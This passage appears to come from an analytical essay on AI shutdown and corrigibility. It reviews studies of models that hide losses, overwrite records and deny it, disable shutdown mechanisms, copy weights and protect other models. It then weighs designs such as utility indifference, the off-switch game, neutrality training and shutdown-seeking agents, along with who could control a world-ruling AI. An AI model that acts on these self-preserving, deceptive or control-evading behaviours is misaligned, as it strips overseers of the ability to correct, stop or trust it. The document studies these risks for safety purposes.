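Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Survive at All Costs*, asked four models to manage a company's accounts and told them that consecutive losses would lead to their dismissal. The accounts covered two profitable years and then three loss-making ones, and each model went through them five times. All four reported the profitable years correctly in every run, but they reported a false profit for the final year in 14 of the 20 runs. Some also overwrote the original records, and three of the four later denied it when the researchers showed them the evidence.

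Avoiding dismissal is a plausible motive for hiding losses, but the experiment compares good years with bad ones. An assistant that had learned to please its employer might also hide a loss. Repeating the loss-making years without the threat of dismissal would show how much the threat adds to the concealment.

Lu and colleagues also gave 20 models 1,000 dilemmas in which the safe choice might lead to the model's shutdown and the risky choice would preserve it at other people's expense. They asked for a public answer and a concealed "inner thought". GPT-5's chat version made the risky choice in 0.9 per cent of its public answers and 92.7 per cent of its inner thoughts. The gap may reveal a hidden preference, but asking for a secret second opinion could also lead the model to write a character with something to hide. One Qwen model showed the opposite pattern, making the risky choice in 25.3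 per cent of its public answers and 1.3 per cent of its inner thoughts, which suggests that the format itself strongly influences the results.

The study's most direct evidence for a self-preserving disposition is a pattern of activity inside the models. The pattern is associated with self-preservation and correlated with the models' risky choices. Adjusting it changed how often they made those choices, so some models have something like a self-preserving trait that affects their behaviour. The experiment does not show that the trait is active in ordinary work, and a trait copied from human characters would produce the same result.

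Wording had a large effect on GPT-4o in a simulation by Masumori and Ikegami (2025), *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*. Agents moved around a grid, used up energy and died when it ran out. In one scene, two adjacent agents had little energy and no food in sight, and either could kill the other and take its energy. The researchers did not tell the agents to survive. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials, but in only 16.7 per cent when the researchers added a sentence saying that it was a player in a simulation game. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half the trials with or without the sentence, and Claude 3.5 Haiku usually shared its energy.

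Masumori and Ikegami think GPT-4o's change may reveal a genuine survival instinct, since it attacked less when it took the scene for a game. However, the agent would have died in both versions. Only the description changed, which fits imitation better than instinct, and they themselves trace the behaviour to survival reasoning in human writing. The samples also seem to have been tiny, because the reported percentages are all multiples of one-sixth. GPT-4o probably attacked in five of six trials, then in one of six after the description changed. A gap at least that large would appear by chance about 8 per cent of the time.

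In another scene, the agents had orders to fetch treasure from beyond a lethal poison zone. GPT-4o's compliance fell from 100 to 33.3 per cent, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time. If those three models had a drive to survive, an ordinary instruction overrode it.

### Models that protect other models

Kahn describes a study by Dawn Song and colleagues at two campuses of the University of California, with results that a drive to finish a task or a misreading of instructions does not explain well. The researchers asked seven models to assess another AI model or manage its files, in scenarios where doing the job properly would lead to the other model's shutdown. Nothing in the prompts asked them to prevent this or stressed the importance of a goal. All seven protected the other model at significant rates. Some raised its scores, disabled the shutdown mechanism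 or copied its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to another server. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7 per cent of trials when its records showed a good working relationship with the other model. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to object openly and argue that the other model deserved an appeal.

Song says her team does not know why the models do this. One possibility the researchers raise is "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents" (Fortune, 2026). A later replication with four models gives this explanation some support and makes loyalty among machines less likely, because the models protected a human employee facing dismissal about as much as an AI facing shutdown. Safety training that teaches models not to harm others could therefore make them worse at carrying out a legitimate shutdown.

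Some models also treated their own shutdown differently when another model was present. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31 per cent of trials when it had information about another model, compared with 1 per cent when it did not. Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that its partner would lose a companion if Flash were gone. A controller without equals might lack this motive, but it would have it if it regarded the many subordinate systems it worked with as partners.

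### From a test scene to a controller

The systems in these experiments had little to protect. Most of their tasks were short, and an agent that exists for one session has no reason to prepare for a shutdown a year away. They also held no lasting power, because the experimenters could end a run whatever the agent did. Many of the scenarios were artificial, with an obvious threat and no harmless options, so the observed rates are a poor guide to everyday use. However, OpenAI's agents did break into a real company, Hugging Face, during a test in July 2026. Low rates are also a poor guide to how a controller would behave, because it would have a permanent task and the means to resist.

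A more direct experiment would put an agent in charge of a simulated power grid for several weeks, with a memory that lasted throughout and ways to entrench itself. The agent's goal would come from training as well as from its instructions. Before anyone mentioned shutdown, the researchers would record whether it made hidden backups or left awkward facts out of its reports. Then they would order it to stop, and vary four conditions independently from run to run:

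- whether the agent had finished its current work;
- whether its instructions gave shutdown priority;
- whether its successor shared its goals;
- whether the order read like a death sentence or a maintenance notice.

This gives 16 combinations. To show that resistance occurred in fewer than one run in 10,000, the researchers would need about 30,000 runs without resistance for each combination, or 480,000 in all. If the agent resisted, they could learn a good deal from far fewer runs. If it resisted a routine order after finishing its work, with clear instructions and a successor with the same goals ready, the most likely explanation would be a drive to survive for its own sake. If it resisted only when the successor had different goals, it would be protecting its goals rather than its existence.

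## Designs meant to make an agent accept shutdown

If Thornley's theorem describes a controller, its builders would have to change what it wants, or how it chooses, before it would leave its button alone. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set out what such a change should achieve. They require at least four things of a corrigible agent:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
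2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least reports the damage.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

An agent that merely stops when someone presses its shutdown button has only part of the first property. The third and fourth properties matter more the longer an agent runs. During a 200-year mandate like the AI Nanny's, a controller would replace all its hardware many times, and everyone who built its first shutdown button would die.

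Soares and colleagues argue that an agent penalised for deceiving people, blocking its shutdown button or building machines without buttons would still want what the penalties forbid. It would have a reason to look for ways of influencing its programmers that their definition of deception did not cover. Nobody, they note, would fix a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil. The risk also accumulates over time. A controller with a 1 per cent chance each year of finding a gap in the rules would have a 39 per cent chance of finding at least one within 50 years and an 87 per cent chance within 200.

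*Existential Indifference* (Mao, 2026) proposes removing any value the agent places on existing for its own sake. Under Mao's definition, though, the agent would still have instrumental reasons to survive.

### Indifference to the button

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of betrayal. A very capable AI would take control of the explosives or the person, but an AI that was indifferent to the threat would have no reason to. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes a more ambitious aim, in which the agent should neither prevent people from pressing the switch nor cause them to press it, and should want to keep the switch working even if it can modify itself.

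Soares and colleagues tried to design an agent that accepts shutdown by combining two utility functions. U_N scores the agent's normal work, and U_S scores how well it shuts down. The simplest combination gives the agent a fixed reward for shutting down after someone presses the button. But if the agent expects 100 from normal work, a reward of 60 gives it a reason to keep the button from being pressed, and a reward of 140 gives it a reason to get the button pressed. A reward of exactly 100 works only until the amount the agent expects from normal work changes.

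They therefore added a correction, *f*, that changes with those prospects. Let *a* be what the agent does before it learns whether anyone will press the button. Its total score is

U_N if nobody presses the button, and

U_S + *f*(*a*) if somebody does, where

*f*(*a*) = E[U_N | no press; *a*] − E[U_S | press; *a*].

The correction adds to the agent's score what it would have expected to achieve if nobody had pressed the button, and subtracts what it expected to score for shutting down. The agent then expects the same score whether or not someone presses the button, so it will give up nothing to cause or prevent the press. Once someone has pressed the button, the correction is fixed and the agent can improve its score only by shutting down well.

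However, the agent will also give up nothing to keep the button working. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes the software for a construction project's heavy machinery. It could make the machines halt when someone presses the button, but this might take a little extra time. With invented figures, its choice looks like this:

| | Machines obey the button | Machines ignore it |
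|---|---|---|
| Score if nobody presses the button | 99 | 100 |
| Shutdown score, U_S, if somebody does | 10 | −1,000 |
| Correction, *f* | 89 | 1,100 |
| Total if somebody presses the button | 99 | 100 |

The agent chooses the machines that ignore the button. A disastrous shutdown does not deter it, because the correction grows to offset the damage. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however small the inconvenience and however great the damage. Before anyone presses the button, the agent behaves just like a maximiser of U_N that is certain nobody will ever press it.

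The correction also gives the agent a reason to arrange for its own shutdown after bad luck. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, its expected score is 5. If it instead builds an arm that presses the button after tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin has landed heads. The expected score without a press is then 10, and the correction gives the agent that same amount after tails, so it gets 10 either way. An agent that could not reach its button might commit to doing damage after a disappointment so that people would press the button. It would also have a reason to remove anything that led people to press the button after what it considered good news, including their own inclination to do so.

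Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might correct this behaviour. They find the agent's neglect of the button harder to fix, because it follows from the compensation itself. Armstrong's own version avoids this neglect, but the agent still acts as if it had false beliefs and so takes bad gambles.

Indifference has one considerable advantage in a controller, because it does not depend on the agent respecting its overseers' judgement. The agent's compensation for stopping is set by its own estimate of what it would gain by continuing. A controller that was sure its overseers were making a terrible mistake would expect a great deal from continuing, and would receive equal compensation for stopping.

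Neglect of the button is a greater problem over decades. Suppose a controller replaced a random tenth of its machines each year and left the shutdown link out of the new ones to save a little effort. After 20 years, only 12 per cent of its machines would still obey the button. The builders could make maintaining the links part of the controller's normal task, but they would then be relying on U_N, which Soares and colleagues treat as a first attempt that nobody should trust. People could also inspect and repair the links, though this is much easier on one computer than on a planet's worth of equipment.

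The builders would also have to decide what shutting down means. Soares and colleagues ask whether an agent halfway through a construction project should stop its machinery at once, which could endanger people nearby, or first dismantle what it has built, which could take days. A controller that ran hospitals and power stations might need months to hand them over, and people would still depend on it during that time, after deciding to remove it.

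### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent that has a positive reason to leave its off switch alone. Its goal is to do what is best for a person, but it is unsure what that is, and it treats her decision to switch it off as evidence about this. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for her to allow the action or press the switch. Switching off is worth 0.

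Suppose the agent thinks an action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1.

If she judges perfectly, she will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. The agent gains 6 by deferring to her, even though no rule requires it to obey.

People make mistakes, however. If she chooses wrongly with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth

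0.7 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.3 × 20 × *e* = 7 − 13*e*.

This is more than 1 only while *e* is below 6/13, or about 0.46. She can be a poor judge and still be worth consulting, because the agent is so unsure. An agent that is more confident needs a better judge:

| Agent's estimate that the action is bad | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Error rate above which deferring no longer pays |
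|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 10% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

An agent already certain of +10 gains nothing by deferring, and loses by it if there is any chance that she will refuse.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for an agent whose beliefs about an action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over its best alternative is

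Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π′ measures how quickly the person becomes more willing to allow an action as its value to her rises, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the agent's best guess. The first term is what the agent gains because her decisions track what is good for her. The second is what it would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. As the agent becomes certain, σ² shrinks towards zero and only the loss remains.

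In some cases the agent should not defer to humans. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the child an off-switch. A controller that had run the world for decades might come to judge its overseers as unfit to control the switch as the toddler is. Under their model, its best choice would then be to disable the switch.

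Builders could delay this by making the agent less sure of itself than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that such an agent does its job less well, and that the loss grows with the number of options it has, which for a controller would be very large. They also acknowledge that in their model the person is the agent's only source of information about what she wants. An agent with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs from them, and then decide whether to proceed. A controller with access to worldwide surveillance would have many such sources.

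*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) gives one reason why an agent that thinks faster and makes fewer mistakes than people might still defer to them. A person knows by definition what she wants, so the agent can learn something new from her refusal. This reasoning works best for a personal assistant with one employer. A central controller's overseers know what they want themselves, but they may be poor judges of what eight billion other people want, and the controller could reasonably think it had better evidence about that than they did.

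The agent must also be unsure whether its aim is right, not just how to achieve it. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that aims to maximise everyone's internal satisfaction but doesn't know what produces it. Such an agent would want to learn whether opiates or stimulants worked better, but it would resist people who tried to switch it off to stop it from drugging them. Because it has no doubt that satisfaction is the right aim, it learns nothing from their objection to that aim.

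### Why an uncertain agent might still not defer

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) raises two further objections, which apply even if the agent is uncertain about the right thing. The agent might not value learning, and what it learns might mislead it.

The off-switch game resembles a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good, which shows that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off in expectation. Good's theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. Neth points out that builders might not want an agent that maximises expected utility, and might prefer a cautious one that gives extra weight to the worst outcome, or one that does not assign exact probabilities to everything. Either kind sometimes does better by its own standards to avoid free information, because the information might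 be misleading. Certainty about updating is also unrealistic, because no feasible computer can update perfectly in complicated cases. An agent that knows it may update badly will sometimes have a reason to refuse free information.

One reply is that builders should avoid such designs. Neth considers this reasonable but sees a serious drawback, because many people are cautious in these ways and would want their machines to be cautious too. Giving up caution about the worst case seems especially unwise in a controller with power over everyone. Still, the objection shows only that deference is not guaranteed. An agent that may update badly will avoid information in some situations, and Neth does not estimate how common they would be.

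The objection about misleading signals is easier to quantify. Neth adapts an example from Stuart Russell in which Rob, an AI assistant, considers booking a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking outright is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5, because she will refuse in the one case in ten where she would dislike the hotel. Neth then supposes that Rob may mishear her answer. On these figures, asking is worse than booking outright once the chance of mishearing her answer, whether yes or no, exceeds about 1.2 per cent. A fairly confident agent gains so little by asking that a small chance of mishearing the answer cancels the gain.

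A controller's overseers would send orders through officials, committees and computer networks that an enemy might have compromised, so the controller would have good reason to doubt whether any shutdown order was genuine. It could ask for confirmation, but a controller that aimed to avoid shutdown could keep finding reasons to ask again.

Another complication Neth mentions is that Rob's questions might change what Alice wants. An agent that aims to satisfy preferences has a reason to make them easier to satisfy. A controller that influenced schools and news for decades could produce a generation that never wanted to switch it off. It could then defer to them on every question and never be told to shut down.

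### Preferences only between histories of equal length

Thornley proposes an agent that has preferences only between possible histories of the same length, meaning that it shuts down at the same time in both. It prefers a good ten-year history to a bad one, but has no preference between any ten-year history and any fifty-year one. If it has to choose between different lengths, it chooses at random.

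This differs from valuing the two lengths equally. If an agent valued a ten-year and a fifty-year history exactly alike, adding a cure for one more disease to the fifty-year history would make it choose the longer one. Thornley's agent would still choose at random, because the histories differ in length.

Together with some further conditions, such preferences imply what Thornley calls neutrality, which means roughly that the agent never gives anything up to make one length more likely than another. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026), which describes tests of this idea, includes an example about an AI that summarises a legal case. The AI has a 65 per cent chance of an early shutdown, in which case its work will score 3, and a 35 per cent chance of a late one, in which case it will score 9. It could write a script that cuts the chance of an early shutdown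 to 25 per cent, but writing it would take time and lower the scores to 1 and 7. The script raises the average score from 5.1 to 5.5, so an ordinary maximiser would write it. A neutral agent would not, because its work would score lower whether the shutdown came early or late.

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to train agents meant to accept shutdown. The agent faces the same situation many times in a row, and each time it chooses how long to run before shutdown. Its reward depends on how well it does compared with the best possible result for that length, and shrinks each time it repeats a length. The agent therefore gets the most reward by varying the length and doing as well as it can within each one.

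Cullen and colleagues tested this on agents that collected coins in small grids, each with a button that delayed shutdown. The test used grids that were new to the agents. Agents trained in the ordinary way scored 0 out of 1 for neutrality, because in a given grid they always made the same choice about whether to delay shutdown. Those trained with the new reward scored about 0.75 or 0.77, depending on the training method. An agent that made the same choice 79 per cent of the time in every grid would score about 0.75, so the choices of these agents varied a lot but were less even than coin tosses.

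The new training also made the agents 11 to 17 per cent better at collecting coins in unfamiliar grids, measured against the most they could have collected in the time they chose. Cullen and colleagues had not expected this. The gap between the agents' performance in familiar and unfamiliar grids was also smaller.

They then gave four language models written choices between shutdown times. After the new training, the models scored between 0.65 and 0.88 for neutrality, compared with 0.06 or less after ordinary fine-tuning. They updated these results on 7 October 2026, after finding that the order of the options had partly driven some earlier ones. In a harder test, with problems like the one about the legal summary, the share of answers that gave up quality to influence shutdown was 5 to 20 percentage points lower with the new training than with ordinary fine-tuning. It was 17 to 27 points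 lower when there was little to gain from influencing shutdown. The result is encouraging because the models had never trained on problems of this type, but written choices are weak evidence of how they would act with real power.

Thorstad objects to the way Cullen and colleagues measure usefulness. Their measure compares an agent only with others that ran for the same length of time, so an agent that stops early and collects one coin can get the top score even if it could have kept running and collected a thousand. He compares this to the reasoning of a tax-dodger who thinks he will be richer if he doesn't pay, whether or not he goes to jail, and forgets that not paying makes jail more likely. Thorstad shows that adding coins that only a longer-running agent can reach can make the loss from stopping early as large as one likes.

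His claim holds arithmetically, with one qualification. Suppose a short run yields one coin and a long run yields *C*. An agent that chooses each with equal probability collects (1 + *C*)/2 on average, so it loses (*C* − 1)/2 compared with one that always stays on. This loss has no upper limit, but it is always less than half of what the agent could have collected. With ten possible lengths, the loss could approach nine-tenths of what the agent could have collected.

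Thorstad acknowledges that Cullen and colleagues know their measure differs from the ordinary idea of usefulness. They also expect real work to differ from the grids, because an agent in use can rarely set its own shutdown time. If every option leaves some chance of each possible running time, a neutral agent doesn't need to choose at random. It can work well and refuse to give anything up for more time.

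This reply answers much of the objection for an office assistant but less of it for a controller, which would have enemies. Suppose saboteurs had a 20 per cent chance of disabling the controller each year, and it could cut that to 1 per cent by using 1 per cent of its resources for guards. If the guards only affected how long it ran, a neutral controller would not hire them, because they would reduce what it achieved over any given running time. The controller would not distinguish between a lawful shutdown order and a bomb, so people would have to protect it.

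By the same reasoning, the agent would not put any resources into maintaining its own off-switch unless its builders made that part of its work. Neutrality also would not stop it from becoming indispensable through its normal work, since good work improves its results however long it runs. And it could still resist a correction that left it running, since it can run equally long with or without the correction, so people would have to switch it off before changing it.

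Confidence in its own judgement would not by itself undo a controller's neutrality between histories of different lengths. It could be sure that the next forty years would go better under its rule and still not prefer to stay in control, because staying would make the history longer. The design's weak point is that training might not produce this neutrality or preserve it. The language models chose, in a single answer, between shutdown after, say, 50,000 steps and after 100,000. Nobody has shown that an agent trained on such choices would remain neutral after decades of making plans that it had to keep running to finish.

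### Agents that want to be shut down

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, go further and propose agents whose only final goal is to be shut down. People would get work out of such an agent by putting obstacles between it and its off-switch and removing them once it had finished its tasks. For example, they might keep the switch in a safe and open the safe in return for useful work.

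Goldstein and Robinson claim that giving an agent the goal of being shut down has three advantages. First, shutdown is easier to define than human flourishing, and programmers can reward it directly in training. Second, an agent that has shut down can't go on checking whether it succeeded. Third, the goal works as a tripwire. If the shutdown switch is in a safe with a cryptographic lock and the agent learns to break codes, it will use the skill to reach the switch instead of attacking anyone.

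The tripwire works only if the agent starts without the dangerous ability. A controller would need to be able to defeat hackers and armies from its first day, so it would either reach the switch at once or face obstacles it could not overcome even with everything it had. Goldstein and Robinson also suggest using shutdown-seeking agents only while developers test their methods, then deploying agents with other goals. That might make development safer, but they accept that the deployed agents would have no tripwire.

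Soares and colleagues had already identified the main danger, which is that an agent that wants to be shut down may do something terrible to make people do it. Suppose a controller cares only about being shut down, and its overseers promise to switch it off after 50 years of good service. It thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that their successors will keep the promise, and a 95 per cent chance that people would switch it off within days if it poisoned a city's water supply. It therefore poisons the water, because that makes shutdown more likely.

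Goldstein and Robinson reply that people can make misbehaviour a poor route to shutdown. They suggest a slow shutdown, which would cut the agent's computing power until it could do almost nothing, without switching it off completely. They also stress that failures would be safe. If an agent produced disturbing pictures to get itself switched off, its makers would only learn to do better next time. Neither reply works well for a controller. Cutting its computing power would leave the world's weapons unguarded, and its first failure could kill a great many people. Goldstein and Robinson also accept that suitable obstacles might be impossible for a superintelligent agent.

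A shutdown-seeking controller would have no reason to disobey an order to stop, even if it had a low opinion of its overseers. It might still resist other kinds of correction. Goldstein and Robinson admit that it could oppose the removal of its shutdown goal, because without that goal it would be less likely to shut down. They also consider an agent that regards itself as identical with all its copies, and so might try to destroy the world to make sure none survived.

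They also discuss an agent that considers disempowering humanity before it attempts shutdown, because it fears that it would not get a second attempt if the first failed. They answer that attacking people would be riskier for the agent than simply making a reasonable attempt, because people might respond by blocking its shutdown. That is a good answer for a machine that people can still overpower, but a controller would already have the power that such an attack was meant to win.

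## Who could correct or remove an agent that holds supreme power

People may be unable to stop a controller even if it is perfectly willing to stop. It could govern for centuries if its off-switch had failed, if no institution had the authority to use the switch, or if everybody feared what would follow a shutdown. An unwilling agent, by contrast, is easy to switch off if it runs on one computer in a locked room.

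*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) divides the ability to stop a system into technical and institutional control. Technical control is having the means to monitor, constrain or stop the system. Institutional control requires identifiable people with the information, authority, independence and time to decide to use those means. In September 2026 Microsoft AI published a draft code under which its models must never resist correction or shutdown. Rosenbacke and colleagues call this the right rule for the machine, but it leaves open who controls the means of shutdown and who decides to use them.

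A controller would be harder to correct or remove, because a singleton can by definition defeat any threat to its supremacy, from outside or within. Bostrom observes that other states now limit the damage a badly run state can do. They may overtake it or invade it, its people may emigrate to them, their inventions may reach it, and their example may inspire reform or revolution. None of these checks would exist under a bad singleton. The law would not help either. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) points out that licensing, liability and sanctions all depend on a state's ability to compel obedience.

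The remaining possible checks are the controller's own goals, its internal structure, and a switch agreed in advance. If the switch works only while the controller chooses to respect it, people are still relying on the controller's goals. If it works whatever the controller wants, the controller no longer holds supreme power. No arrangement can therefore give the controller supreme power and also guarantee that people can remove it.

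### The AI Nanny's goal lock and expiry date

Goertzel's AI Nanny relies mainly on its own goals, which it has a strong inhibition against changing. This inhibition guards against small alterations that could add up to a large one over two centuries of repairs and upgrades, and against attempts by a faction to rewrite the goals in its own favour. But it also blocks corrections, because they too would change the goals.

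Goertzel considers the objection that programmers who discovered a mistake could not fix it. He calls this a tough problem without a perfect solution, and points to the machine's mandate to keep an open mind about whether it is misinterpreting its goals. He admits that the machine might misinterpret this mandate too.

The mandate to keep an open mind about interpretation also covers only some mistakes. Suppose the programmers told the machine to abolish involuntary death, and it took this as a reason to ban mountaineering. A thoughtful person could point out the misreading. But if the programmers had forgotten to include any concern for personal freedom, the machine would be reading its goals correctly, so the mandate would give it no reason to reconsider them.

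Even if the AI Nanny misread its goals, people could only make suggestions. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) uses a comparable European Union procedure to show how weak such a check can be. If enough national parliaments object that a draft law takes over matters better left to them, the European Commission must review the draft, but it may keep it. In 2012, objections from twelve parliaments passed the threshold for the first time. The Commission withdrew the draft, but said this was because the draft lacked support in the Council, where the member governments vote. The AI Nanny would face no body like the Council that could block its plans.

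The expiry date gives the machine a reason to preserve itself. It must hand the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, so it has to stay in power until a suitable one exists. Goertzel's answers to questions suggest that the 200 years is firmer as a minimum than as a maximum. If people learned how to launch a good Singularity after only 20 years, he would have them wait the other 180, on the grounds that patience is a virtue. If they still hadn't learned after 200, they could launch the AI Nanny again for another couple of hundred years, perhaps with a new condition for giving up control. Either people or the machine could think of that condition, so the machine might help set the terms of its own extension.

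If each 200-year term has a probability *r* of ending in renewal, the expected number of terms is 1/(1 − *r*). The AI Nanny would rule for an average of 400 years if the chance of renewal were 50 per cent, and 2,000 years if it were 90 per cent. It could use each term to influence that chance, and it would supervise the research meant to make it unnecessary. Since it must block technologies that threaten its work, it could judge each attempt to build a more intelligent AI slightly too dangerous.

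The Roman Republic managed temporary supreme power better. According to Rost, the Senate could appoint a dictator in an emergency for up to six months, with a mandate to preserve the constitution. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Rost thinks the arrangement worked because a dictator had only a limited advantage in ability, the community expected him to step down, and he faced credible consequences if he refused. A controller would be far abler than its overseers and have little to fear from them. Its term would also be 400 times as long as a dictator's, so nobody alive at the end would remember governing without it.

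### Who holds the switch

Builders who don't trust the controller's goals could keep a key that lets people change those goals. Whoever held the key would rule through the controller, using its surveillance and robots. The more reliably the controller accepted correction, the more power the keyholder would have.

Someone who can only shut the controller down has less power than someone who can also direct it, but could still use the switch for blackmail. A controller that wanted to keep running might do favours for anyone who could switch it off. A controller with no preference about shutdown would ignore such threats, but people who relied on it for their safety might give in.

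Goertzel discusses the fear that the AI Nanny's developers would secretly program it to obey only them. He replies that they would have good reason not to, because people who suspected an override might capture and torture them for the password. He adds that an open, international and democratic process would make such a trick less likely. The point about openness is sound, but the argument from torture is weak. Suspicion alone would put the developers in danger, and leaving out the override would not easily dispel it. If they expected to be suspected anyway, they might prefer to have the password and control of the robots. The official holders of a publicly known key would face the same danger, since everyone would know whom to attack.

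Usurpers have usually needed soldiers, police and officials, some of whom could refuse to carry out orders. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, warn that AI systems able to do their work would let a small group seize power without much human cooperation. They worry about systems openly loyal to one leader and systems with secret loyalties that tests fail to reveal. An AI Nanny with a secret override would be an extreme case of the second danger, because it would already control the world when its developers used the override.

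In a comment on *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong reader argues that people who seized power with AI would make it very easy for a misaligned AI to take power, because they would have to trust the AI and could not easily use other people to control it. A usurper who replaced the officials around a controller with machines would remove the people most likely to notice that the controller had begun to act on its own.

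Such a regime might also last much longer than past dictatorships. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that succession is the main reason totalitarian regimes have not lasted longer. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their regimes were very secure while starving millions. The regimes softened only under successors who were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. Caplan thinks these successors lost faith largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier.

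He concludes that totalitarian rule would be most stable under a world government, which leaves no outside world for comparison, and under a leader whose life could be extended indefinitely by technology. A controller would have both advantages. It would not grow old, and it would not need a ruling party in which secret doubters could rise to the top. A person who ruled through a controller would still die eventually, but could order it to keep enforcing his wishes.

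Caplan gives a 5 per cent probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. He lowers this to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and raises it to 25 per cent if only one country remains. He offers these numbers to make disagreements clear, and they rest on a few twentieth-century regimes run by people. A controller also need not be totalitarian, since it might do nothing except stop wars. The figures are more useful as a comparison, because they show how much Caplan thinks the existence of other countries reduces the risk.

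Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan replied that any world government would begin democratically, and that the danger was what it might become later. A key that allowed its holders to correct or remove the agent would carry the same danger. Its first holders might be wise and carefully chosen, but many other people would hold it over 200 years.

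### When stopping the controller is dangerous

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) discusses the idea that people will have several checkpoints at which they can intervene before an AI causes a catastrophe. They could act while it still depends on them for resources, before the economy is fully automated, or before it gains access to weapons of mass destruction, and finally they could shut it down. The builders of a controller might deliberately take it past the earlier checkpoints because it needs independent supplies and military force to do its job, and then only shutdown would be left.

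That checkpoint becomes harder to use as people come to depend on the machine. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) warns that people may be unable to shut down an AI built into power grids, communications and finance without disrupting civilisation. Shutting down a central controller carries further dangers. If it keeps the peace, countries may have let their armies and alliances lapse. If it contains dangerous technologies, everyone who wants them will get a chance to build them once it stops.

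A simple calculation shows how this affects the decision. Suppose that leaving a misaligned controller in power would mean a loss of 100, and that stopping any controller, aligned or not, would mean a loss of *L* from the disorder that followed. If *m* is the probability that the controller is misaligned, people should stop it when

100*m* > *L*.

Soon after launch, while the old institutions still work, *L* might be 5, and people who were 5 per cent sure that the controller was misaligned would have enough reason to shut it down. Two generations later, *L* might be 60, and they would need to be 60 per cent sure, even though the controller would have shaped much of their evidence. If *L* rose above 100, they should leave the controller running even if they were certain that it was misaligned. Its willingness to stop would then make no practical difference, because no sensible person would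 order it to.

*L* can rise without the machine plotting to raise it. Rost describes three ways in which an authority with superior abilities could outgrow its mandate. Legislatures might notice how well it performs and vote to give it more tasks. In a crisis, it might exceed its powers so successfully that legislatures approve afterwards. Its responsibilities also have no clear boundaries, so almost any problem can seem connected with one it already handles. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly argue that people give control away "one delegation at a time".

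A self-preserving agent could encourage people to depend on it just by working well, but an agent without a drive to preserve itself might do the same because its job was to be useful. Overseers could therefore learn little about an agent's motives from growing dependence. They could still limit that dependence, for example by keeping open the institutions whose work the agent had taken over.

### Several key-holders

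Giving keys to several people makes it harder for one person to seize the controller or stop it by mistake, but the more of them who must agree, the more likely a needed shutdown is to fail. In the table, each key-holder decides independently and has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly trying to stop the controller, perhaps because of a bribe or a threat, and a 20 per cent chance of failing to act when shutdown is necessary.

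| Rule | Chance of a wrongful shutdown | Chance that a needed shutdown fails |
|---|---|---|
| One holder decides | 5% | 20% |
| Any one of five can stop it | 23% | 0.03% |
| Any three of five can stop it | 0.1% | 6% |
| All five must agree | Less than 0.0001% | 67% |

Rosenbacke and colleagues praise the rule at rocket launches that a "no-go" from any station holds the launch. That works because a delayed launch is seldom a disaster. Stopping a controller could be disastrous, so its builders might use different rules for different decisions. Any one of the five key-holders could block an increase in the controller's powers, while a shutdown might require three of them. A change of goals might require all five, because a corrupt change could be the hardest to reverse.

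The table's figures depend on the holders' independence, which the controller could undermine. Suppose it supplies most of their information and has a 30 per cent chance of persuading them all at once that nothing is wrong. The chance that a needed shutdown fails under the three-of-five rule then rises from 6 to 34 per cent, and adding more holders could not bring it below 30 per cent.

Rost expects the checks on an agent to fail together whenever it far surpasses its overseers, because every check depends on the overseers' ability to judge its performance. With a central bank, one check can make up for another's weakness. Even if the bank explains its reasoning poorly, a legislature can change its mandate and governments can replace its leaders. Giving the key-holders their own inspectors and sensors would reduce the problem, but it could not help them judge a decision that no human could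 understand.

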